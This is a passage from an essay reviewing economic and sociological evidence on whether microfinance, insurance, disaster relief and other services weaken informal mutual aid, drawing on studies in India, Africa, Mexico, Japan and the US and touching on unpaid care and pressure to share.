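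These results are statistically stronger than the headline results. The evidence that unlikely borrowers lost more ties than likely borrowers is weaker. In Karnataka, the difference had a p-value of 0.086 before adjustments and 0.29 after, and in Hyderabad there was no clear difference. It is safer to conclude that unlikely borrowers lost at least as many ties as likely ones.

The labels were also imperfect. The program classed 54 percent of households as likely borrowers in the Karnataka villages without microfinance, but only about 33 percent in those with it, so the label may not have meant quite the same thing in both. A simpler statistical method gave balanced labels and similar results in Karnataka. Some unlikely borrowers did take loans, and microfinance borrowing rose about a fifth as much among unlikely borrowers as among likely ones. But the pattern remained among pairs in which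 neither household had joined, though this check is only suggestive because households chose whether to join.

### From loans to advice

In Karnataka, a new source of credit weakened villagers' ties for advice about as much as their ties for borrowing and lending things like money and rice. Between unlikely borrowers, ties for borrowing and lending were 5.2 points less likely to last where BSS had opened, and ties for advice were 5.0 points less likely. Villagers often borrow from the same people they consult, so someone who stops borrowing kerosene from a neighbour may also stop getting her advice about a sick child.

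The pattern in Hyderabad was less clear. Unlikely borrowers in the early neighbourhoods reported about 0.4 fewer people they could exchange small loans or goods with, compared with an average of about 4. They also reported slightly fewer people for advice and company, but that difference could be due to chance. Likely borrowers, by contrast, reported about 0.5 more people for advice and company. Banerjee and colleagues take this gain as further evidence that effects spread from one kind of tie to another.

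It also conflicts with their other measure for Hyderabad. They could not map the whole city network, so they asked people how many neighbours they knew with particular traits, such as five or more children or a permanent government job, and used a statistical model to estimate who was tied to whom. On that measure, ties between likely borrowers fell. Both measures show that unlikely borrowers lost ties, but they give different results for likely borrowers.

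Unlikely borrowers also found it harder to borrow informally. In Karnataka, their loans from friends fell by 562 rupees (p = 0.089), about half of what such households owed friends elsewhere. Their loans from self-help groups, in which women lend to one another, fell by 845 rupees (p = 0.029). In Hyderabad, their borrowing from friends did not fall, but they borrowed less from self-help groups and possibly less from moneylenders, whose loans are hardly mutual aid.

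The more serious loss was protection against drops in income. If an unlikely borrower's household in Hyderabad lost 500 rupees of monthly income per person, it would typically cut non-food spending by about 29 rupees per person in a late neighbourhood and about 65 in an early one (p = 0.022 for the difference). Likely borrowers' protection did not change detectably. Even in the early neighbourhoods, households absorbed most of the shock in other ways, but those who lost protection had gained little from the loans.

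Banerjee and colleagues don't claim that the lost ties caused all of this. Borrowers might, for instance, have become less willing to pay into a village fund for the poor, which would have hurt non-borrowers even if everyone had stayed friends. The study also doesn't show that microfinance did more harm than good overall, and the economists say their findings give no direct reason to discourage it.

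### Why turning up depends on who else turns up

The loss of ties among households unlikely to borrow is puzzling because these households still needed each other. If borrowers had lost interest in lending to them, these households had more reason to keep up with one another. Most economic models of friendship would predict that they would do so, because the models assume people can seek out whomever they want.

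Another possible explanation is that unlikely borrowers had been connected through friends who then took loans. Three households all tied to one another can keep each other honest, since cheating one means losing both friends. If one starts borrowing from BSS and drifts away, the tie between the other two might weaken. But groups of three unlikely borrowers were also 7.8 percentage points less likely to survive intact in villages with microfinance (p = 0.008), and in Karnataka, groups that included likely borrowers were no more likely to break up than groups without them.

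Banerjee and colleagues therefore built a model in which people keep and make friends by chance, in a shared place such as a tea shop or village square. They did so after seeing the Karnataka results and before analysing Hyderabad's. It works as follows:

1. Each household decides how much of its time to spend at the tea shop, without being able to choose whom it will meet there.
2. Two households meet only if both turn up. If each is there 80 percent of the time, they meet with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
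3. Friends who don't meet lose touch. Strangers who do meet become friends if both want to.
4. Going is therefore worth more when more of the people one might befriend are going too.

With two groups, likely borrowers (H) and unlikely borrowers (L), a household chooses to spend the share of its time

e = (u + w_H · e_H + w_L · e_L) / c,

up to a maximum of 1. Here u is how much it enjoys the tea shop regardless of company, c is how costly its time is, and e_H and e_L are how often each group turns up. The weight w_H is what the household would gain from ties with likely borrowers if they were always there. It multiplies the number of such people by the chance that both sides want a tie and by what a tie is worth. The weight w_L does the same for unlikely borrowers.

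For example, suppose c = 1 and u = 0.4 for everyone. Likely borrowers put a weight of 0.375 on each other and 0.125 on unlikely borrowers. Unlikely borrowers put a weight of 0.4 on likely borrowers, who more often have something to lend, and 0.1 on each other. Both groups then turn up 80 percent of the time, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

Microfinance then halves the chance that a likely borrower wants a tie with an unlikely one. A tie forms only if both people want it, so the weight each group puts on the other also halves, to 0.0625 and 0.2, if the ties that still form are worth as much as before. Two unlikely borrowers could still offer each other the same things as before.

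At first, likely borrowers cut their time to 75 percent. Unlikely borrowers cut theirs further, to 64 percent, because they have lost more. Each group then finds fewer people at the tea shop, so both cut back again, with likely borrowers settling at 70 percent and unlikely borrowers at 60.

| Pair | Chance of meeting before | Chance of meeting after | Change in friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two likely borrowers | 64% | 49% | −23% |
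| One of each | 64% | 42% | −67% |
| Two unlikely borrowers | 64% | 36% | −44% |

Friendships between unlikely borrowers fall by almost half, although microfinance didn't directly affect them. They fall further than friendships between likely borrowers because unlikely borrowers had relied more on the other group to make the tea shop worth visiting. In the full model, everyone spends less time at the tea shop when any kind of tie becomes less valuable, but which group loses most depends on the numbers used.

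The model also explains why advice might decline along with lending, since people exchange both when they meet in places like tea shops. But nobody counted visits to tea shops, so the evidence for the model is indirect. Banerjee and colleagues say that it may not be the right explanation, or the only one. For example, borrowers may have had less time because of their new businesses.

The model also doesn't fit the 2012 results in Hyderabad well. When people's time is valuable enough, the model has only one stable outcome for any given set of values, so once microfinance disappeared, people should have returned to the tea shop if they valued ties as they had before. But two years after lending ended, the early neighbourhoods still had fewer ties. People may be slow to start going out again, or the extra years of credit may have permanently changed their needs.

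### Insurance and people without it

Studies of insurance, which villagers often provide informally for one another, offer other evidence on spillovers.

Ghana introduced national health insurance district by district, mostly in 2005 and 2006. *Crowding out of solidarity?* (Strupat and Klohn, 2018) compared surveys from 90 districts before and after the insurance began. Working-age adults outside formal jobs reported giving 40 percent less in regular gifts of money and goods, a fall of 29 cedis a year. Their own spending on health care fell by about 12 cedis. The insurance therefore seems to have eased the financial burden on sick people's friends and relatives as well as on the sick themselves.

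The timing suggests that this wasn't only ordinary crowding out among insured people. The scheme had been running for an average of eight months by the later interviews, and just 19 percent of Ghanaians had joined by the end of 2006. Since gifts fell by 40 percent so soon, people were probably also giving less to some relatives and neighbours who had no insurance. Strupat and Klohn point out that this would be especially worrying if those relatives and neighbours couldn't afford the premiums.

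The estimate may also be too high. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 58 cedis. The amount that people reported receiving fell by only 18 percent, which could be chance. Every gift has a giver and a recipient, so reports of giving and receiving should be similar. Recipients may forget gifts they feel they ought to return, and givers may exaggerate their generosity.

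Friederike Lenel and Susan Steiner tested the spillover more directly in an experiment in Cambodia. Strupat and Klohn report that people in the experiment gave less to others once insurance was available, even to those who had not bought it. A giver might think that someone who could have bought insurance and didn't has a weaker claim on her help, which would be hard on a neighbour who could not afford it.

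*Formal Insurance and the Dynamics of Social Capital* (Cecchi, Duchoslav and Bulte, 2016) describes a public goods game in Uganda, in which villagers chose how much of their money to put into a common pot that benefited the whole group. Villagers contributed less where insurance was available. The uninsured, who tended to be poorer, accounted for the difference, even though it was the insured who now needed others less. The uninsured may have expected less in return from insured neighbours, as the model of two neighbours trading favours would predict, or they may have resented being left out. Their contributions alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

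Games played in Ethiopia and Mexico suggest that insurance's effect on social ties depends on the type of risk. Nigus, Nillesen and Mohnen (*The effect of weather index insurance on social capital*, 2018) found that insurance based on a weather measure, such as rainfall, reduced contributions to a public goods game in northern Ethiopia. They attribute this partly to people becoming more self-sufficient and partly to free-riding, since one household's insurance can also benefit others. Freudenreich, Ibanez and colleagues (*Formal insurance, risk sharing, and the dynamics of other-regarding preferences*) found that insurance reduced gifts and trust in a game with rural Mexican households when a misfortune struck everyone together. They could not confirm the effects they had predicted for misfortunes that struck one person at a time.

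This casts doubt on the hope that insurance will cover shared disasters while neighbours keep helping each other with individual misfortunes, such as a broken leg. If insurance makes neighbours trust each other less, they may be slower to give that help too. But these were games played for small sums with an experimenter present, and people who keep back some money in a game may still help their neighbours in daily life, for example by fetching water.

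Insurance can also reduce giving to the institutions that people turn to in trouble. *God Insures Those Who Pay?* (Auriol, Lassebie and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Accra, Ghana, that gave randomly chosen members of a Pentecostal church free funeral insurance. Members then divided money between themselves and various causes. Those with insurance gave less to their church than members who had only heard about the policy. If insured members also gave less at Sunday services, the church would have less money to help members without insurance.

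The insured also gave less to a secular charity and a national prayer event, neither of which would have paid them anything after a death in the family. Auriol and colleagues conclude that members saw generosity as a way to earn God's protection, and that insurance made this generosity less necessary. Their surveys suggest that members also counted on material help from the church community. The effect reversed during revival weeks, when churches hold intense services and raise more money than usual, and a second experiment in 2019 found the same reversal. A service may therefore reduce giving in ordinary weeks but not when people feel most attached to the group.

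A fall in informal help matters less to people who were getting little of it. *Health insurance, a friend in need?*, a study based on financial diaries from rural Kenya, found that households with weak informal support cut their other spending by about 25 percent after an illness that insurance did not cover, but kept spending much as before when it did. A family with nobody to ask for help may gain more from being able to pay the doctor than it loses from weaker ties among its neighbours.

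### Services that build ties

Microfinance does not always weaken ties. Benjamin Feigenberg, Erica Field and Rohini Pande found in 2013 that it brought members of the same loan group closer, as Banerjee and colleagues report. A loan makes a woman less dependent on her neighbours, but many microfinance lenders also require borrowers to attend regular meetings, where she sees the same few women again and again.

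The two findings are compatible, because Feigenberg, Field and Pande studied people inside the groups and the Karnataka study covered whole villages. Borrowers could become closer to one another while the village as a whole lost ties. The extra ties that likely borrowers reported in Hyderabad fit this explanation. The loss of ties between unlikely borrowers is harder to explain this way, since new friendships among borrowers should mainly replace borrowers' old friendships with non-borrowers.

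Savings accounts have had more encouraging effects. In Nepal, Margherita Comola and Silvia Prina found that people who received an account by lottery kept more of their existing ties and formed more new ones with people who had not received one. In Kenya, Pascaline Dupas and colleagues found that access to accounts increased gifts between people. An account may give its owner something to share, whereas a microfinance borrower must make a repayment every week and may have nothing left when a friend asks for a small loan. Cash payments can also benefit people who don't receive them. When Mexico paid poor families through its Progresa programme, families in the same villages who did not qualify also consumed more, and Manuela Angelucci and colleagues traced the gains through networks of relatives.

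A service delivered to a whole village can still weaken ties, as a World Bank programme in the Gambia did. It gave about 500 randomly selected villages an average of $10,000 each, a large sum for places with 30 to 40 households and a yearly income of about $700 per person. Villagers chose together what to buy, such as a mill or a tractor. *Development Projects and Economic Networks* (Heß, Jaimovich and Schündeln, 2021) compared exchanges within 28 villages that had received money and 28 that had not, and found less interaction in the villages that had received it, according to *Money can't always build a better community* (Sauter, 2022).

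The cause was probably different from the one in Karnataka. A village tractor is most useful to people with land, and villages that received money became more unequal. Leading families increased their contacts, while villagers as a whole had fewer. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the grants caused conflict, which small private loans did not, because they were large and villagers had to agree on how to spend them. Tocqueville expected making decisions together to bring people closer, but it may have divided some of these villagers.

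Help in emergencies held up better. Villagers reported whether they had suffered an illness, a death in the family or a poor harvest, and separately what they had exchanged with others. People who had suffered more had received more support, and this was equally true in villages with and without the project. Mills and tractors don't help people pay for a funeral, so Gambians still had to rely on each other for that.

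## Does shared need create solidarity, as disaster studies suggest?

After an earthquake or a flood, people who barely know each other dig through rubble together, share food and take in strangers. Some researchers have concluded that shared need creates solidarity and that living safely, with one's needs met, suppresses it. If they are right, a service that meets everyday needs could do lasting damage to people's ties. The evidence that need prompts people to help is strong, but there is much less evidence that ties weaken when the need goes away.

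### Fritz, Quarantelli and Solnit

The American sociologist Charles Fritz asked why large disasters "produce such mentally healthy conditions". He wrote *Disasters and Mental Health* in 1961, drawing on 18 years of experience and research that began in wartime Britain, and it appeared unchanged in 1996. He argued that people in ordinary life suffer mostly alone, but a disaster puts everyone in the same danger and gives them urgent, obvious things to do, so they become what he called a community of sufferers.

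In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli (1993) drew on more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center and on work in three dozen countries. He reported that, contrary to popular belief, panic is extremely rare in disasters, crime almost always falls, and survivors typically carry out over 90 percent of rescues. Most victims turn first to relatives and friends for food and shelter, and formal relief organisations are among the last places they look.

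Rebecca Solnit, an American writer, brought these ideas to a wide audience in *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009). She used letters, memoirs and interviews to describe five disasters, from the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Many survivors remembered the days of improvised kitchens and shelters with something close to joy. Solnit, who admired Kropotkin, argued that people can organise themselves well when institutions fail, and that frightened officials often make matters worse.

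Quarantelli's evidence is the broadest of the three and is convincing about how people behave in the first hours and days. Solnit's is vivid, but people who found those days meaningful are probably more likely to write about them. Her account of New Orleans also includes white residents who shot at black men passing through their neighbourhood, so solidarity among neighbours did not always extend to strangers.

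None of this research shows that people cooperate because institutions have failed. Neighbours do most of the rescuing largely because they are already there, and they would presumably do so even in a town with an excellent fire service. Quarantelli also found that fire departments, utilities and other organisations usually mobilise quickly, though he blamed them for most of the problems that arise. He warned against romanticising what individuals can do, since neighbours can find someone under a collapsed house but can't operate on her or restore the electricity. In the disasters he studied, informal help and formal services mostly increased together.

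### Help after Hurricane Hugo

Hurricane Hugo killed 33 people in North and South Carolina in September 1989. A year later, for *In Search of Altruistic Community* (1995), Kaniasty and Norris questioned 1,000 adults in two southern cities that the storm had damaged and two that it had not. They asked how often people had received and given 16 kinds of help in the two months after the storm. The table shows average answers for five of these, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (many times).

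| Kind of help | Received, no loss | Received, some loss | Received, heavy loss | Given, no loss | Given, some loss | Given, heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up | 1.58 | 2.22 | 2.75 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.57 |
| Meals or groceries | 1.52 | 2.18 | 2.61 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.71 |
| Tools or equipment | 1.29 | 1.82 | 2.26 | 1.69 | 2.05 | 2.36 |
| Advice on how to do something | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.53 | 2.34 | 2.45 | 2.78 |
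| Showing interest in how someone is | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.26 | 3.21 | 3.22 | 3.38 |

People who lost more received more help, especially practical help. They also gave more, which is harder to explain by need alone, because a family with a ruined house has less to spare. Emotional support was more common than practical help in every group but varied much less with losses. People seem to listen to and comfort each other even in ordinary times, while few need a neighbour's help to remove a fallen tree until one damages their house.

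The figures probably exaggerate the amount of help somewhat. When Kaniasty and Norris asked 53 people in Charleston the same questions twice, nine months apart, respondents remembered receiving more help the second time. The questions also asked whether "anyone" had helped, so some answers may include help from relief workers.

Some victims received less help than others with the same need. Black and white respondents who had lost nothing received similar amounts of help, but white victims received considerably more than black victims who had suffered as much. Victims who had left school after eight years also received less than better-educated ones. These differences held after adjustment for the size of people's social networks, but not for income. Since the neighbourhoods were largely segregated by race and wealth, black victims' neighbours may have wanted to help just as much but had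 fewer spare rooms and generators.

Older people generally received less help than younger people, but those who were injured in the storm or feared for their lives received about as much practical help and advice as younger people in the same position. So the community of sufferers that Fritz described did exist in the Carolinas, but some victims benefited much more than others.

### What happens after the first weeks

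Psychologists distinguish the help people receive from perceived support, their belief that others would help if they needed it. After disasters, the help people receive often increases while perceived support falls. *Social support, interpersonal, and community dynamics following disasters caused by natural hazards*, a review of more recent research, also found that a surge in help was followed by a decline in perceived support and sense of community.

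Kaniasty and Norris had seen a severe case among older people in a poor part of Kentucky. After serious floods, these people received little help, much less than they had expected, and their perceived support fell, which accounted for part of the damage to their mental health. This finding is hard to reconcile with the optimism of Fritz's question, at least where help is scarce.

Norris, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *Social support mobilization and deterioration after Mexico's 1999 flood*, interviewed 666 people in two Mexican cities six months after the floods and mudslides of October 1999, and followed most of them for another year and a half. They scored each answer against a sample from four other Mexican cities, whose average they set at 50. Help from outsiders was above average, at 53.7, while help from family (50.3) and friends (50.4) was about average.

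Relatives and friends may still have given extra help early on. The interviewers asked about the previous two months, so the first round missed the weeks when help usually peaks. But the findings suggest that any surge in help from friends and relatives had ended within half a year, while many people were presumably still rebuilding.

Perceived support then recovered in Villahermosa but not in Teziutlán. In Villahermosa, where the damage was mostly to property and few people moved, it was slightly below normal at six months (48.6) and back to normal after two years (50.7). In Teziutlán, mudslides had destroyed whole hillsides, and 60 percent of respondents had lost a relative or friend. The authorities moved the affected families to a new settlement outside the city, where a bus into town cost a quarter of a day's pay. Perceived support in Teziutlán was 43.0 at six months and 43.1 after two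 years.

Teziutlán's experience suggests that shared suffering isn't enough to create lasting solidarity. Experiments elsewhere suggest that the severity of a disaster also matters. *Disaster, Aid and Preferences* (Becchetti, Castriota and Conzo, 2016) reports Castillo and Carter's finding that moderate damage from Hurricane Mitch in Central America increased cooperation, while extreme damage undermined it. It also lists studies that found more cooperation among Katrina evacuees in Houston and less trustworthiness in areas hit by Chile's 2010 earthquake.

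Norris and colleagues suggest that perceived support declines because everyone in a damaged neighbourhood needs help at once, people are tired and short-tempered, and friends grow weary of hearing about the disaster before victims have finished talking about it. But early help can offset some of the decline. Norris and Kaniasty followed victims of Hurricanes Hugo and Andrew and found that those who received more help at first later lost less confidence in others.

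People may also become less willing to accept help. In *A Rapidly Changing Ecology of Aid*, Rhodes and Besbris (2024) repeatedly interviewed members of 59 households in the two years after Hurricane Harvey flooded their homes in 2017. The residents, from a middle-class community, described immense and seemingly universal support at first. But over time they became less likely to accept offers of help, even when they could have used it, according to Rice University's *Study*.

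Disasters seem to remove the usual embarrassment of asking for help. Everyone can see why a flooded family needs a meal, nobody blames the family for it, and many of its neighbors are in the same position. A parent who asks about a baby's fever on an ordinary night has none of these advantages. Disasters are therefore a poor guide to how readily people would help each other if everyday services disappeared.

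The COVID-19 pandemic lasted longer than most disasters but followed a similar course. In the spring of 2020, volunteers in Britain set up thousands of local mutual aid groups, many on WhatsApp or Facebook, to shop for neighbours who had to stay at home. Few reliable counts exist of how many groups lasted, partly because a group chat can stop being used without anyone declaring it closed.

National surveys, which measure help only roughly, show that the share of people in England helping non-relatives fell after the pandemic's first year and had not recovered by 2025–26. The drop may just mean that people could do their own shopping again. But if the emergency had taught many people a lasting habit of helping, the later figures should be higher.

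### Do existing ties help people recover?

The political scientist Daniel Aldrich argues in *Building Resilience* (2012) that ties formed before a disaster can matter more to recovery than the scale of the damage or the amount of aid. He compared neighbourhoods and villages after four disasters, including Tokyo's earthquake of 1923 and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Places where more people voted, protested or founded local organisations tended to recover faster. These activities are indirect measures of whether neighbours would lend each other a room, and they may partly reflect political influence.

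Aldrich also found that well-connected communities could gain in ways that harmed other people. In some villages in Tamil Nadu, the councils that brought in aid left widows and Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste order) off the lists of recipients. In New Orleans, neighbourhoods with high voter turnout were better at keeping out trailer parks for people who had lost their homes.

Researchers surveyed older residents of the Japanese city of Iwanuma seven months before the tsunami of March 2011, and surveyed 3,421 of them again about two and a half years after it. The two surveys made it possible to study how the disaster affected social ties. *Residential relocation and change in social capital* (Hikichi, Sawada and colleagues, 2017) compared 79 people who had moved into temporary housing together with their old neighbours and 96 who had moved on their own, some into housing assigned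 by lottery.

People who moved as a group saw their friends more often than before the tsunami. The average frequency rose from 3.9 to 4.4 on a six-point scale from "rarely" to "almost every day". Those who moved alone socialised less and took part in fewer activities. They also scored lower on a measure of trust, mutual help and attachment to their community. Group movers did not improve on that measure, perhaps because thin walls and crowding caused friction.

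Survivors chose whether to move as a group or alone, and those closest to their neighbours may have been more willing to move with them. To reduce other differences between group and lone movers, Hikichi and colleagues repeated the comparison using only people from the flooded area. Among these people, group movers' socialising increased somewhat more than in the first comparison. Lone movers still reported less trust, mutual help and attachment than before, but their socialising fell by less, and the decrease was no longer statistically significant.

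The families in Teziutlán also moved to a single settlement, but they came from different parts of the city and had to leave their friends behind. In Iwanuma, neighbours who had already run fire brigades and safety drills with each other stayed together, and they later organised activities and met city officials regularly. Living among people one already knows therefore seems to matter more than living among people who have suffered the same disaster.

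This gives some support to those who worry about AI that meets everyday needs. If help in an emergency depends on people already knowing each other, small favours may be worth keeping up in case the power fails and chatbots become unavailable. But people can also get to know each other through fire drills and hobby clubs, which don't require anyone to go without a useful service.

### Does official relief displace neighbours' help?

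Few studies compare how much neighbours help each other in similar places that received different amounts of disaster relief. Researchers more often compare households within one disaster area, which doesn't show how relief affects neighbours' help across the area as a whole.

In those comparisons, people with more ties tend to get more of both kinds of help. *Social Capital and Disaster Recovery* (2013) found that after the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, China, households with larger networks at the Spring Festival (Chinese New Year) received more government money for rebuilding, and more people gave them money and materials. In Louisiana, *The Effects of Personal Network and Local Community Contexts* (1996) found that people's networks affected five of seven measures of their use of formal aid. The same cousin may help a household fill in the forms and rebuild the kitchen. But we can't tell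 from these findings whether the cousin would have done more if the government had done less.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from rural Ethiopia, where drought is common and food aid is almost the only public safety net. *Food Aid and Informal Insurance* (Dercon and Krishnan, 2003) uses three rounds of a survey of 1,450 households in 15 villages from 1994 and 1995. Five villages had a food programme throughout, seven had one some of the time, and three had none.

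Officials distributed the food rather haphazardly. More than half of the households that received it had not been poor in the previous round, and more of it went to places that had just had the best rains than to those with the worst. The food still helped poor families eat better, largely because villagers shared with one another. At this stage, mutual aid complemented relief by partly correcting the officials' mistakes.

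But a related paper by the same researchers, *Risk Sharing and Public Transfers*, reports evidence "consistent with crowding out of informal insurance". In villages with food aid, they found less evidence that people helped each other through misfortunes that struck one household at a time, according to a summary from the Oxford research group GPRG. A family might share in the relief grain after a drought but get less help when its own ox died. This resembles the results of the insurance games in Mexico and Ethiopia, where cover against shared disasters also seemed to weaken cooperation.

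The evidence is suggestive at best, because the food aid was not assigned at random. Other studies found that the best predictor of receiving aid was whether an area had previously had a programme. Some of those areas may have first received aid because a famine had exhausted people's ability to help each other, in which case weak informal support would have come before the aid.

A study in Sri Lanka suggests that relief can also support generosity. In late 2011, seven years after the Indian Ocean tsunami, Becchetti and colleagues recruited 382 borrowers from one microfinance lender, only some of whom had suffered damage. The borrowers played a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Those who had suffered damage gave less and expected to receive less than the others.

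Among people with the most damage, however, a large amount of recovery aid offset this effect, especially on what they expected from others. Becchetti and colleagues think that people who remember being rescued from a desperate situation may want to be generous in turn. Aid may also have left them with less need to save for the next disaster. Lenders and charities did not hand out aid at random, and dividing an experimenter's money is quite different from minding a neighbour's child. Still, if relief generally taught people to leave generosity to institutions, aid should have strengthened the effect rather than offset it.

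### The banker's paradox

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides gave a different reason to worry about a life without crises in their 1996 paper on friendship and the "banker's paradox". A bank prefers to lend to people who are likely to repay, but those who need money most are often the worst risks. People who trade favours face the same problem, because someone who is seriously ill needs a lot of help and may never be able to return it.

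In the earlier model of two neighbours who trade favours, the helper gives up 6 today to keep an arrangement worth 18 in future favours. If one neighbour falls ill, a purely self-interested partner will help her only if the chance that she recovers and resumes the exchange is at least one in three. If nursing her means giving up 15, the chance has to be at least five in six, so the more help she needs, the less likely she is to get it.

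Tooby and Cosmides argued that our ancestors could escape this trap by being hard to replace. If anyone else in the camp could take over a sick woman's half of the exchange, a self-interested partner would lose nothing by abandoning her. But if she is the only one who can find water in the dry season, or who reliably takes his side in quarrels, he has a strong reason to keep her alive. They suggested that people therefore evolved to want to be valued for qualities that others lack, and to notice readily who values them that way. On this account, friends have a real stake in each other's welfare and don't keep a running tally of favours.

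A service can make people easier to replace. Suppose the neighbours can use a service worth 2 whenever either needs an everyday favour. Keeping the arrangement is now worth only 9 more than relying on the service, so a self-interested neighbour will give up 6 to help in a crisis only if the chance of recovery is at least two in three. The service weakens her reason to help in a crisis even though it handles only everyday favours.

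Tooby and Cosmides also argued that a crisis shows people which of their friends are true, because only those who care will make large sacrifices to help. People who can rely on hospitals, police and insurers face fewer such tests. They may have many pleasant acquaintances and still feel lonely, because they have never found out who would help them in serious trouble.

This account of a familiar feeling is plausible, but it rests mainly on reasoning about how our ancestors lived. If safety deprived people of close friendships, friendships should be weaker in countries with extensive public protection. But Van Oorschot and Arts found almost no link between social spending and ties with friends after adjusting for wealth. People can also judge their friends in other ways, such as by noticing who remembers that they had a bad week or who keeps a secret.

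Disaster studies examine what happens when need suddenly rises, so they cannot show whether social ties decay when need falls and stays low. To find that out, researchers would have to follow communities for years as they became safer. The recovery in Villahermosa is slight evidence against decay. Perceived support there returned to normal while people's needs were presumably falling, and support from family and partners ended slightly above normal.

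A lack of crises may hide weak support as well as solidarity. Before the floods, the older people in Kentucky expected more help than they later received. Without the floods, they would have kept overestimating their neighbours' help, but they would not have lost any friends.

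## Who bears the costs of informal help?

Researchers who study crowding out mostly count hours, gifts or ties, so a lower count looks like a loss. But an hour of help also takes an hour of the helper's time, so a service that replaces it could leave both people better off. The service could also reach people nobody was helping.

### Unpaid care

Worldwide, women spend 2.5 times as many hours as men on unpaid care, according to UN Women's *What is unpaid care work and how does it power the economy*, and the gap is wider where public services are scarce. The International Labour Organization estimates that care responsibilities kept 748 million people out of the labour force in 2023. Of these, 708 million were women, according to UN DESA's *Unpaid care work prevents 708 million women from participating*.

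The gap is smaller in the United States. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), about 6,100 people aged 15 and over described how they spent one day in 2025. The table gives average minutes per day, including people who spent no time on the activity.

| Activity | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Household activities, such as cooking and cleaning | 143 | 95 |
| Caring for people in the same household | 37 | 22 |
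| Caring for people in other households | 10 | 8 |
| Phone calls, mail and email | 15 | 8 |

Help to other households is the closest of these to mutual aid, and women and men do almost the same amount. Men were slightly more likely than women to help an adult in another household on a given day (6.1 percent compared with 5.3 percent). The case for relieving women is therefore much stronger for care at home than for favours between neighbours. The case may also be stronger at some ages. Among people aged 55 to 64, men spent 9 minutes a day helping other households and the average for both sexes was 14, so women must have spent nearly 20.

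The survey probably misses some relevant help. It records only a person's main activity, so a call about a baby's fever might count as a phone call rather than as help. Its averages also combine people with very different burdens. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 38.2 million Americans gave unpaid care to an older person in 2023–24. On a given day, 28 percent of them provided care, and those who did spent an average of 3.9 hours on it.

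A chatbot could take over only a little of this work. The household tasks that suit it best are paperwork and planning, on which women spent 13 minutes a day and men 7. If AI did all the paperwork and planning, the 48-minute gap between women and men in household activities would shrink by 6 minutes. The worry of remembering what needs doing might shrink by more, but the survey doesn't record it because people worry while doing other things.

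### Pressure to share

Relatives can also make claims on a person's money. Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, measured how much people in 26 Kenyan villages would give up to hide income from relatives and neighbours. Each participant received either 80 or 180 shillings, and only the participant knew which. Participants divided the money between savings and an investment that paid back either five times the stake or nothing, depending on a coin toss. Some had to announce their investment and its result to everyone in the room, while others could keep both private.

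A woman with 180 shillings who invested no more than 80 could pass for someone who had received the smaller sum. She would end up with 300 shillings on average if she invested 80, compared with 360 if she invested 120. Even so, women with the larger sum were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest 80 or less when they had to make the announcement. Among women with close relatives in the room, the difference was 42 percentage points.

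Men did not change their investments in this way, but they were about as willing as women to pay directly for secrecy. Jakiela and Ozier let some participants pay 10 to 60 shillings to skip the announcement. Of the 627 who could afford it, 190 paid, giving up an average of 15 percent of their earnings. Since most people declined, the typical pressure must have been lower. Jakiela and Ozier estimate that women expected to lose a little over 4 percent of any income others could see, and 8 percent if relatives were present.

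Some people in Cameroon paid to borrow money they already had so that they would look poor. *Pretending to Be Poor* (Baland, Guirkinger and Mali 2011) found that 19 percent of the loans observed at credit cooperatives went to members with enough savings in the same cooperative to cover the whole loan. Borrowing instead of using those savings cost them a net 24 percent a year. Some may have wanted to keep their savings intact, but members said in interviews that a loan made friends and relatives think they had nothing to spare, which discouraged requests for help.

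The Kenyan participants were hiding a windfall, which they may have felt more obliged to share than wages. *The Social Tax* (Carranza, Donald and colleagues, 2025) studied the wages of 474 cashew workers in Côte d'Ivoire, who on average gave 25 to 35 percent of their income to people outside their households. The economists offered some of the workers a private savings account that accepted only earnings above their previous level and stayed locked for three to nine months. Workers offered the account earned 9.4 percent more than the others, although only 43 percent opened one.

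A second experiment suggests that secrecy was a large part of the account's appeal. When the account was private, 60 percent of workers took it, but only 14 percent did when the bank would text people they knew about it. Workers with accounts did not give noticeably less to others, so the account seems to have relieved pressure without reducing help. But it did not lock away workers' usual take-home pay, and an account that also did so might have left relatives with less.

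Relatives' requests for money that feel like a tax may also be claims for repayment. Baland, Bonjean and colleagues report in *The Economic Consequences of Mutual Help in Extended Families* that in western Cameroon, older siblings typically support younger ones early in life, and the younger ones later help when the older ones have children. A man who hides his savings from his older sister may be avoiding an unfair demand, or he may be withholding money he owes her for helping to raise him.

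### People who get little help

The anthropologist Carol Stack's *All Our Kin* (1974) is a classic study of mutual aid among poor people in a black neighbourhood in the American Midwest, which she called The Flats. Relatives and friends there traded food, clothes, cash and childcare almost daily, which kept families from going hungry but made saving nearly impossible. When Magnolia and Calvin Waters inherited $1,500, they hoped to buy a house, but within six weeks they had spent the money on winter coats for the children and on relatives' rent, travel and funerals. Carranza and colleagues cite the case as an example of pressure to share. The welfare office was also partly to blame, because it stopped the family's benefits until the money was gone.

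Desmond (2012), in *Disposable Ties and the Urban Poor*, found that evicted tenants in poor American neighbourhoods often relied more on people they had just met than on relatives. These ties helped families meet daily needs but soon broke, and they left people more suspicious of each other. Desmond's dissertation, *Eviction and the reproduction of urban poverty*, reports that most evicted tenants avoided asking relatives for help.

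The two studies are about forty years apart, but they don't prove that family networks weakened in between. Stack spent her time among people who were helping each other, while Desmond studied people who had just lost their homes, some presumably because no relative could cover the rent. Stack also found people on the edge of the networks. One woman in The Flats took things from her cousin but would not lend her an outfit, and the cousin resolved never to give her anything again.

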